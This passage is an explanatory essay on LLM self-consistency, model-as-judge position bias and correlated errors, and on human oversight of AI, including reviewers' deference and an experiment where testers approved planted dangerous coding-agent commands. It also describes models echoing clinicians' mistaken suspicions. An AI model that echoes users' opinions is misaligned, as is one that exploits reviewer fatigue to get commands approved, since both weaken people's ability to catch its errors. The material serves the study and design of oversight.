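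High self-consistency is harder to interpret. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 people in a graduate course collected from three versions of GPT-4.1, taking 50 answers to each question. The questions were either graduate-level science with four options or competition mathematics with whole-number answers from 0 to 999. The most common answer was more often right when self-consistency was high, but the rank correlation was only between 0.20 and 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match. It was higher in mathematics for every version of the model, probably because two wrong answers are much less likely to match when there are a thousand possible answers than when there are four.

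On the science questions, the full GPT-4.1 was the most self-consistent version but no more accurate than a smaller one. In 77 percent of cases, at least 80 percent of its answers agreed, and in 48 percent of those cases the answer they agreed on was wrong. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and newer models are much more accurate, so its error rate is out of date.

A smaller check on newer Claude models found a similar pattern. Opus 4.7 was more self-consistent than Sonnet 4.6, but its most common answer was right on 58 percent of 48 science questions, compared with 63 percent for Sonnet, a difference of only two or three questions. Consistency was a better guide to correctness for Sonnet, whose highly consistent answers were wrong 20 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for Opus.

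Asking a question repeatedly does not reveal an error that the model makes consistently. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90 percent of the time, about 45 of 50 attempts will repeat the mistake. On 28 percent of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every person who tried them, even though they had written their own prompts. Ding notes that a few of the questions may have faulty answer keys.

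### Changing the order

Some apparent agreement comes from an answer's position in the list of options. When Ding shuffled the options in 48 science questions, the smaller model's majority answer stayed the same across orders for only 35 percent of the questions. The model also chose whichever answer was listed as option D about 16 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for an even spread.

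Order matters especially when a model acts as a judge. Companies often have one model compare two answers and choose the better, because this is cheaper than paying people to do it. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges by showing them pairs of answers in both orders. They measured position bias as

|P(first answer wins) − 0.5|

Position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Yet when Norman and colleagues repeated the same comparisons, Qwen agreed almost perfectly with its own earlier verdicts (0.992). A check that only repeated the comparisons would have made the most biased judge look like one of the best. The newer and larger models mostly had less position bias, though GPT-5.4 still scored 0.083.

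A low average position bias can hide many changed verdicts, because a judge may favor the first answer in some pairs and the second in others. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) counted the changes for four judges choosing between two candidates. Swapping the order reversed the choice in 24 percent of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53 percent for the least consistent.

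The bias can also depend on the task. Norman and colleagues measured a bias of only 0.041 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on chat answers, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that the same model strongly favored whichever candidate came second in a test on summaries. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no such preference in that test. A company therefore can't rely on a position-bias score measured on somebody else's task.

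The order does not cause every changed verdict. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran two judges on identical text, with the randomness setting at zero, and some verdicts still changed. A tester has to repeat each order several times to separate the effect of order from this variation.

A judge's choice is more likely to be right if it stays the same after a swap. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges matched the reference answer on 60 to 69 percent of the pairs where the judge kept its choice, and on 47 to 51 percent of the others, which is about chance. A stable choice carries some information, unlike a valid Zande verdict, but it is still wrong about a third of the time.

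### Reversing the claim

The closest equivalent of the Zande test is to ask a model about a claim and then about its opposite. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 models this way, using pairs of statements in which exactly one was true. One pair consisted of the claims that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two. The models judged each statement separately, so four results were possible.

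| "Smaller" | "Larger" | What a tester can conclude without knowing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | One answer is wrong |
| No | No | One answer is wrong |
| Yes | No | Nothing, though both answers are right |
| No | Yes | Nothing, though both answers are wrong |

A model that tends to answer "yes" will contradict itself when the statement is reversed, just as strong poison kills both fowls. But if a model always treats sixty-one as the larger number, reversing the statement reverses its answer, and the two answers are consistent. Only someone who knows the arithmetic can tell the last two rows apart.

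Gorbett and colleagues measured how often this matters, using false claims that two models had both accepted. Before any correction, both models also accepted the true opposite in 71 to 98 percent of these cases, depending on the set of questions, and this contradiction exposed the error. Much of this came from a general tendency to answer "yes". After the researchers corrected for that tendency, contradictions exposed only 30 to 78 percent of the shared errors. If developers train models to be more consistent, this check will find fewer of the mistakes that remain.

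Klem and Peters used a similar check, giving models quarrels told from each side. This caught models that cleared whoever was speaking, but it would have missed a model that blamed the same innocent person in both versions.

### Asking another model

A second model may not share the first one's bias toward "yes" or toward the first option, but it was probably trained on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes coincide more when the models come from the same developer, and also when they are more accurate.

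In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions. The best single model was right on 90.5 percent, but a user would have needed an answer key to identify that model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so the vote missed correct answers that some models gave.

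Two models that favor the same answer letters would sometimes make the same mistake by chance. Ding allowed for this when comparing GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both were wrong on 14 science questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Their letter preferences alone would have produced about five matches. The sample is small, but the models came from different companies.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. If k forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts leaves this share of the error variance:

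(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

Averaging three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 leaves 85 percent of a single model's error variance, compared with 47 percent for three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2. The second and third models therefore add little. Some of the models' correlation could arise even among ideal forecasters, because they would all have large errors when an unlikely event happens.

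Choosing a second model from another family sounds like a remedy, but it may not do much. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two models accept, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept a quarter of false claims. If the correlation between their errors falls from 0.36 to 0.26, the share of false claims that both accept falls from 13 to 11 percent. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each model's error rate halves, that share falls to 5.5 percent. Gorbett and colleagues used a simple classifier to read models' judgments from their internal activity. They found the same fall in correlation from pairs in one family to pairs from different families, but shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. A more accurate second model is therefore likely to help more than one that is only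 different.

In the Yi procedures, there is little reason to expect errors from reading the bubbles around an egg yolk to coincide with errors from reading the cracks in a bone, but neither sign carries information about the illness. Language models often have relevant information, but they tend to make the same mistakes as each other. The Yi client also tells the second diviner what the first one recommended. A user who does this with a second model may bias it toward the first model's answer, and can avoid that by asking the original question without mentioning the answer.

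### How people respond to agreement

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction almost directly in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1. Everyone saw the model's overall advice. Half also saw two of its separate assessments, one based on the car's photographs and the other on its specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed.

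| When the two assessments agreed | Participants who did not see them | Participants who saw them |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |

Seeing the agreement made people follow the advice more, whether the advice was right or wrong, while seeing a disagreement had almost no effect. This supports the prediction, although the results for wrong advice with agreeing assessments come from only eight cars. Participants also could not have known that the researchers had made agreement uninformative. Agreement often carries some information outside the laboratory, so they may have applied a sensible habit where it did not work.

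*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) observed quiz teams that could consult two AI systems. Wrong AI advice misled teams in 1.7 percent of the cases where they had started with the right answer. The rate rose to more than 10 percent when both systems agreed on a wrong answer. But teams passed up correct advice more often than wrong advice misled them, so ignoring the systems would also have lost them points.

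A single dissenting answer can make people more careful. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people made predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Strong agreement among the advisers led people to rely on them too much, while one dissenter reduced the pressure to go along. Small panels improved accuracy over a single adviser, but larger ones did not improve it further. The advisers were simple statistical models trained on the same 500 cases, with GPT-4o putting their reasons into words, so even a unanimous panel did not provide independent opinions.

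### Testing on known answers

A nurse can test a model the way the Mambila test a spider, by asking questions she can already answer, such as ones about drugs she knows well. This is often the best check available to one person, because it compares the answers with the truth and not just with each other. She learns less about how the model will answer questions outside her field, such as one about her lease.

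A model's training text may also have contained the answers to the test. On some of the questions in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, models gave near-certain forecasts, which suggests that they had been trained on the outcomes. The researchers repeated the analysis on 414 questions without signs of this problem and found about the same correlation. A user who tests a model on last year's news may likewise be measuring its recall rather than how well it predicts.

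People then need to compare the score with guessing, which many Nuosu did not do when they judged predictions of a baby's sex. On a benchmark that Norman and colleagues used, Llama 3.3 70B chose the correct answer from a pair 66 percent of the time, while guessing would get about half right. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.28, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

### Keeping score

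Most divination lacked a complete record of verdicts, written down before the outcomes and scored afterward. Such a record would have been possible for predictions of a baby's sex, since each birth shows whether the prediction was right. A diviner who got 15 of 20 right would deserve attention, because someone guessing does that well only about 2 percent of the time. But if 50 people guessed, on average one would do that well by luck, so a careful client would want to see the same diviner predict another 20 births.

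For forecasts from a language model, the record can include how sure the model was. The Brier score is the average of

(p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. A company can calculate this for thousands of forecasts, but only if nobody drops the embarrassing ones.

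For many questions that people bring to models, the outcome comes late, covers only part of the question, or never comes.

| Question | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Does this program run? | Running it |
| Will the supplier deliver by June 1? | The delivery date |
| What did my friend mean by this message? | Asking the friend, if the friend is candid |
| Should I leave my job? | The results of leaving or staying, but never both |
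| Was I unreasonable to my sister? | No later event |

A person who leaves a job on a model's advice finds out how leaving went but not how staying would have gone. An organization that makes many similar decisions can test the advice by following the model in some randomly chosen cases and its usual practice in the others, then comparing the results, but a person can't do this with a single decision about a career or marriage.

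The question about the sister has no outcome to record. A researcher can compare the model's answer with a panel's judgment, as studies using the Reddit forum on quarrels do. That measures the model's agreement with the panel, but a model trained on what people write may have learned the panel's prejudices too.

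## Whether deference weakens human oversight of AI

Even when no later event can show whether an answer was right, an organization can have a person examine it before anyone acts on it. A doctor checks an AI system's diagnosis, a judge reads a risk score before deciding on bail, and a programmer approves each command before a coding agent runs it. These are forms of human oversight, in which a person can review, correct or stop what an AI system decides or does. Oversight protects nobody if the reviewer defers to the model as an ordinary user might.

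### What a reviewer needs

To stop a wrong answer, a reviewer must notice that it may be wrong, have grounds to judge it, be willing to override it, and have the power to do so. For example, a caseworker who spots a mistaken refusal of benefits cannot help the applicant if the software offers no way to change the decision.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar list: causal power, knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Self-control includes staying attentive, which may be impossible for someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles all day while nothing happens. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person with power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for the result. By that standard, an organization that gives a reviewer 20 seconds per case and no access to the file cannot fairly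 blame the reviewer for missed errors, though Elish's concept of moral crumple zones suggests that it may do so anyway.

Each mechanism drawn from divination would damage a different part of this work.

| Mechanism | What it would damage | How |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent impartiality | Noticing the error | Nobody seems to have a motive to mislead, so the reviewer looks less closely |
| Echoed opinion | Grounds to judge it | The model repeats the reviewer's own suspicion, which then looks like a second opinion |
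| Cheaper blame | Willingness to override | An error costs the reviewer less if the model made it too |
| Explained-away failure | Noticing the next error | The reviewer excuses past mistakes and expects too few new ones |

None of these mechanisms affects reviewers' power to override the model, which depends on how the organization sets up the job. For the other parts of oversight, the prediction is that reviewers will let more errors through when a mechanism is present than when it is absent, given the same model, cases and time. The prediction is wrong if removing the mechanism makes no difference, for example if reviewers catch just as many errors when overriding the model exposes them to blame as when it does not.

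### How much review can gain

Let *e* be the model's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. Then

final error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model is wrong 5 percent of the time, and the reviewer corrects 40 percent of its errors but makes 2 percent of its right answers wrong. Review then lowers the error rate only from 5 to 4.9 percent. Right answers are 19 times as common as wrong ones, so the few that the reviewer changes cancel out nearly all the corrections.

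The same reviewer does much better with a worse model.

| Model's error rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| 20% | 13.6% |
| 5% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 2.6% |

Review reduces errors only when the model's error rate, e, is greater than f / (c + f), which is 4.8 percent for this reviewer. If a hospital keeps the same reviewers while its model improves, they could eventually add more mistakes than they remove, even though they work exactly as before.

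This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. A hospital might reasonably accept several unnecessary scans to avoid one missed tumor, and would then keep a reviewer who catches missed tumors even if that reviewer raises the total number of errors.

Deference lowers both *c* and *f*. A reviewer who approves everything corrects no wrong answers and spoils no right ones, so the final error is the model's own. Deference therefore does harm only where the reviewer could have told wrong answers from right ones, and whether they could have cannot be determined from a count of approvals.

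### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can measure how many errors reviewers catch only if they know which answers are wrong, and the simplest way to know is to plant the errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint from August 2025, describes such a trial. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. Some were randomly assigned to receive error-free suggestions, and others to receive suggestions containing clinically significant mistakes. About 70 percent of the participants consulted the model, and those exposed to the mistakes scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

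The course evidently did not fully protect the physicians from bad advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The trial also compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap may come from physicians who benefited from the good suggestions.

Explaining an AI's recommendations does not reliably keep people from being misled by its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

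In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

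In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short justification either way. People working alone got 45.8 percent right. Those with the assistant got 71.0 percent right on puzzles where it was instructed to be correct and 31.5 percent where it was instructed to be wrong. Access to the assistant also raised confidence by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, although roughly half of its answers were wrong.

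People who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers about 80 percent of the time. This figure overstates the assistant's influence, because its wrong answers, such as "ten cents", were the ones people tend to reach by themselves. The drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the harm.

In the third experiment, about half of the 450 people received a small payment for each correct answer and immediate feedback on whether they were right. The table shows how often people overrode the assistant after consulting it. The last column applies the formula, on the generous assumption that everyone who overrode a wrong answer then found the right one.

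| Group | Overrode right answers | Overrode wrong answers | Overrides help only if the model's error rate exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 7.3% | 20.2% | 27% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 12.4% | 20.0% | 38% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 7.8% | 42.3% | 16% |

Payment and feedback made people better at telling good answers from bad ones, not just more suspicious. But they still followed most of the wrong answers, even though they learned after each puzzle whether their last answer was correct. We would expect this if people explain failures away, but also if the puzzles are hard, since knowing that an assistant is often wrong does not tell anyone which of its answers to reject. Shaw and Nave changed payment and feedback together, so we cannot tell from the experiment which of them helped.

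These participants chose when to use the assistant and nobody asked them to check it, so they were not acting as reviewers. Shaw and Nave also note that surrender is not inherently irrational, because deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best policy.

### When doctors override good advice

Too little deference can also produce errors. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model in addition to their usual resources. Access did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, but the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with only the usual resources. *AI Consilium* describes two later trials in which a model improved physicians' performance, but physicians with a model still did not reliably beat the model alone.

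*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions, then saw a model's answer with the sources it cited. The physicians judged whether the sources supported the model's answer and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

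The published counts also imply that the model was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent, so *e* in the formula was 12.5 percent. Physicians who had adopted every answer would therefore have outscored those who used their own judgment. The physicians' final answer was right in 31 of the 92 cases where the model was wrong, so *c* was 34 percent. Their final answer was wrong in 67 of the 644 cases where the model was right, so *f* was 10 percent. At those rates, the model would have to be wrong about 24 percent of the time before the physicians' judgment improved on its answers.

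Physicians are still needed, because real patients do not arrive with a written summary and a list of options, and somebody has to examine them. Llama-4 Scout, the model that supplied the answers, was weaker than the best systems available, so a stronger model would have made even fewer errors for the physicians to find.

Chanda and colleagues argue that the physicians were not deferring indiscriminately. When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 65 percent of the time. Physicians did so in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These are small numbers, and the study did not assign citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been harder to detect. Still, reading a citation is a way of checking the model's answer, and it can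 mislead the physician.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

Many coding agents, which are models that write and run software, ask the user for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" again and again stop paying close attention. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of these requests.

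That rate alone does not show that people approve without reading, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of commands if 99 in 100 were safe. Better evidence comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent. An automated check that uses a model to classify each command blocked 937, or 89 percent.

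Having a person check as well would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped only from 937 to 943, because the testers caught 6 of the 116 that the automated check missed. They caught about 5 percent of the commands the check missed, compared with about 15 percent of those it blocked. A second reviewer is less useful when it overlooks the same things as the first, as with two language models that make the same mistakes.

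Anthropic was arguing for a change to its own product. The experiment measured missed dangers but not harmless commands wrongly blocked, and the testers had none of their own files at risk. A programmer who could lose a week's work might read more carefully or be in more of a hurry.

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The drop fits fatigue better than any mechanism drawn from divination, because the agent seemed no more impartial at the fiftieth request than at the first. Part of the drop may also have come from fast, careless testers getting through more requests.

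Users of Claude Code treat plans very differently from commands. They reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes. Many of these rejections probably concern what the user wants rather than mistakes in the plan, but people who reject plans this often are not treating the agent as an oracle. They seem to pay attention when they have a decision to make, and much less when a request interrupts work they have already approved.

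### Judges and child protection workers

Professionals who work with risk scores often overrule them. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes an experiment with the Public Safety Assessment, a score that American courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time. Other studies in the review also found frequent overrides.

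In a study of 62 judges, some made better decisions than the algorithm recommended, and others made worse ones. The better judges were significantly less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating conditions or violent charges against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is not a particularly good predictor of misconduct before trial. Both groups had information beyond the score, but the better judges seem to have picked out the details that mattered.

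The most encouraging evidence comes from *Better Together?* (2025), a randomized field study of child protection workers deciding which reports of possible harm to investigate. The algorithm reduced the workers' tendency to investigate Black children, particularly those it scored as low risk. The workers prevented some of the additional investigations of Hispanic children that the algorithm would have caused. Review was useful because the workers and the algorithm tended to err in different directions, which was mostly not true of the person and the automated check in the coding experiment.

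### What automation bias leaves unexplained

Researchers often attribute these failures to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues quote an older definition, in which people use an automated result as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The term describes what reviewers do but doesn't explain why, since a reviewer may approve a wrong answer because they fear blame or because they are half asleep.

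Time pressure is another possible explanation for deference. Ben Green, a Ford School professor who studies government algorithms, says human overseers have many cases to get through on a tight schedule (Ford School, 2025). In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made participants less accurate but no more likely to follow the assistant's wrong answers. Among those who consulted the assistant, participants with the limit followed 72 percent of its wrong answers, and those without a limit followed 75 percent.

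Justified trust can also lead reviewers to approve answers in ways that look careless. Suppose a system is wrong once in a hundred cases, a proper check takes ten minutes, and a reviewer who checks a wrong answer catches the error 40 percent of the time. Catching one error then takes about 42 hours of checking. That may be worthwhile for cancer diagnoses, but not for restaurant recommendations.

To separate these causes, experimenters could keep the model's accuracy fixed and change one condition at a time.

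| Possible cause | What to vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper blame | Whether auditors examine overrides or approvals | Reviewers override less when auditors examine overrides |
| Apparent impartiality | Whether reviewers learn that the vendor profits from approvals | Reviewers who learn this catch more errors |
| Echoed opinion | Whether the model sees the reviewer's first impression | Reviewers keep more of their own mistakes when it does |
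| Explained-away failure | Whether a report of past errors includes an excuse | Reviewers who read the excuse catch fewer errors |
| Inattention | How many routine cases precede the error | Reviewers catch fewer errors after more routine cases |
| Time pressure | How long reviewers have for each case | Reviewers with more time catch more errors |

The test for blame compares two kinds of audit because any audit may make people concentrate. If auditors check the same number of cases in both groups, extra concentration should help both equally. Only concern about blame gives reviewers a reason to approve more in one group and override more in the other. Testing for justified trust requires a different experiment, which varies the model's accuracy to see whether reviewers relax only as much as the accuracy warrants.

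The trials of human review described above show that reviewers often miss errors, but none varied blame or apparent impartiality, so they don't show that reviewers miss errors for the reasons divination suggests. *Don't blame me* (2026) comes closer, with an oversight task that ended in a drone crash. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had a meaningful choice. But the study measured how responsible people felt afterward, not whether they would have caught more errors if the blame had fallen elsewhere.

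There is somewhat more evidence that models echo their users' opinions. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) ran 61 medical cases 20 times each under three conditions: the model alone, the model after an expert clinician's comments, and the model after misleading ones. As the title indicates, clinicians' input could make the models' recommendations better or worse. A doctor who types in a correct suspicion may get a better answer, but the model may also repeat a wrong suspicion and give reasons for it. In both cases, their agreement is no longer an independent check on either the doctor or the model.

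### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess who can get credit. Under Article 14, the companies that provide these systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it, and stop the system. The overseers must also be able to stay aware of the danger of automation bias, meaning "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, organizations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

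These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment delayed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

Article 14 deals most directly with a reviewer's power to override the system and knowledge of its limits, and a reviewer who has both is better placed than one who has neither. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker protection, since the physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still did worse with flawed advice. The Article also leaves open who takes the blame for an override that turns out badly, so a reviewer with full authority to disagree may still find it safer not to.

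Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, concludes that overseeing high-risk decision support is too big a task for the judges using it to handle alone, and proposes another way of involving them. A judge can notice that a score looks odd for one defendant, but someone would have to compare thousands of cases to discover that scores are too high for a whole group of defendants.

### Ben Green's criticism

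Requiring a human reviewer can make matters worse if it leads people to think a bad system is safe. Green (2021) argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, after surveying 41 policies. He writes that the evidence suggests people are unable to perform the oversight these policies require. The policies then give governments a reason to adopt flawed algorithms, and allow vendors and agencies to avoid accountability for the harm. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the front-line worker who approved the decision.

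Experiments on public opinion support the part about legitimacy. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants to evaluate decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants thought an algorithm's decisions were less fair than a human's. This gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even if the human barely examined it. It closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight lends legitimacy to a flawed process. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, likewise found that people viewed joint human–AI decisions much as they viewed human ones.

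These results are hard to reconcile with Boyer's theory of ostensive detachment, which implies that a verdict is more credible when no person seems to have written it, because here people trusted a verdict more when a person appeared to be responsible for it. People may want a judge they can address and hold to account, even one who could be biased. The resemblance to divination is that a visible procedure makes a verdict acceptable, whether or not it makes the verdict more accurate.

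Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would have to review and approve that case before the agency adopts the system. He does not propose removing people from these decisions. An agency could offer evidence like the child protection study. Many agencies could measure *e*, *c* and *f* in a pilot before they buy anything, and they would then know whether their reviewers correct more errors than they add.

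### Remedies for reviewers

People who record their own judgment before seeing a model's answer keep an independent basis for evaluating it. Incorrect advice does more damage when people see it before they have made up their minds. Recording a judgment first also helps people notice when a case needs another look, because they can see where they disagree with the model's answer.

Suppose a model is wrong on 5 percent of yes-or-no questions, a reviewer is wrong on 20 percent, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 23 percent of cases, including four fifths of the cases where the model is wrong. But the model will be right in 83 percent of the disagreements, so a reviewer who always kept their own first answer would be wrong four times as often as one who always deferred. Resolving the disagreements requires more evidence or another person. Chanda and colleagues had physicians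 answer before seeing the model's answer, and the physicians still switched from a right answer to the model's wrong one in 17 of 48 cases.

The other drawback is the work involved. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which people overseeing an AI system that graded tests mostly started grading all the tests themselves. This gives a reviewer solid grounds to judge each grade, but it saves no labor. Some participants suggested concentrating on tests where they expected the system to do worse, such as those with full marks, no marks or unusual answers. An organization could likewise ask for independent judgments only on risky cases and a random sample of the rest.

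Having the model explain more is an easier way to give reviewers grounds for judging its answers, but it has not worked well. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people used an AI model's advice to predict incomes and whether offenders would commit another crime. Adding analysis written by a language model did not significantly change how often they followed wrong advice or rejected right advice.

Protecting people who override a model is meant to make them more willing to do so. An employer could promise that a reviewer who records a reasonable ground for disagreeing will face no worse consequences than one who approved the same case. There is some reason to expect this to matter, since mock jurors in the experiments blamed radiologists more for rejecting a correct AI finding. But none of the trials discussed here tested such a promise, and it could increase *f* along with *c*. Protecting only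 overrides would give a nervous reviewer a reason to reject good answers, so the promise should cover reasonable approvals too.

Planting known errors among ordinary cases gives reviewers a reason to keep looking and lets their employer measure *c* directly. Anthropic's experiment did this with one command per tester. A company that planted 100 errors and found that reviewers caught 40 would know *c* to within about 10 percentage points. To measure *f*, it would also need correct answers that look suspicious. The planted errors must never take effect, and they must resemble the system's real mistakes, or reviewers will learn to spot only the planted ones.

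*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that agencies randomly audit officials' responses to AI recommendations and look for officials who approve faster than anyone could read or who never override. These signs can expose a reviewer who does nothing, but they cannot identify a good one. If a model is wrong 5 percent of the time, a perfect reviewer overrides 5 percent of its answers, but so does someone who picks 5 percent of them at random. On yes-or-no questions, the random reviewer would raise the final error rate to 9.5 percent.

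Rotating reviewers mainly addresses fatigue. Testers caught fewer dangerous commands as long coding sessions went on, which suggests that shorter shifts could help, but they caught only about 17 percent even when they were fresh. A newcomer may also question excuses that colleagues have come to accept, such as the belief that the system fails only when somebody enters the data badly. But a newcomer hasn't seen the system's earlier mistakes and may at first trust it as much as the original reviewer did, so an employer who rotates staff needs to pass on a written record of past errors. To test rotation, the employer could assign some teams to two-hour shifts and others to full days, and plant the same errors at the same times in both.
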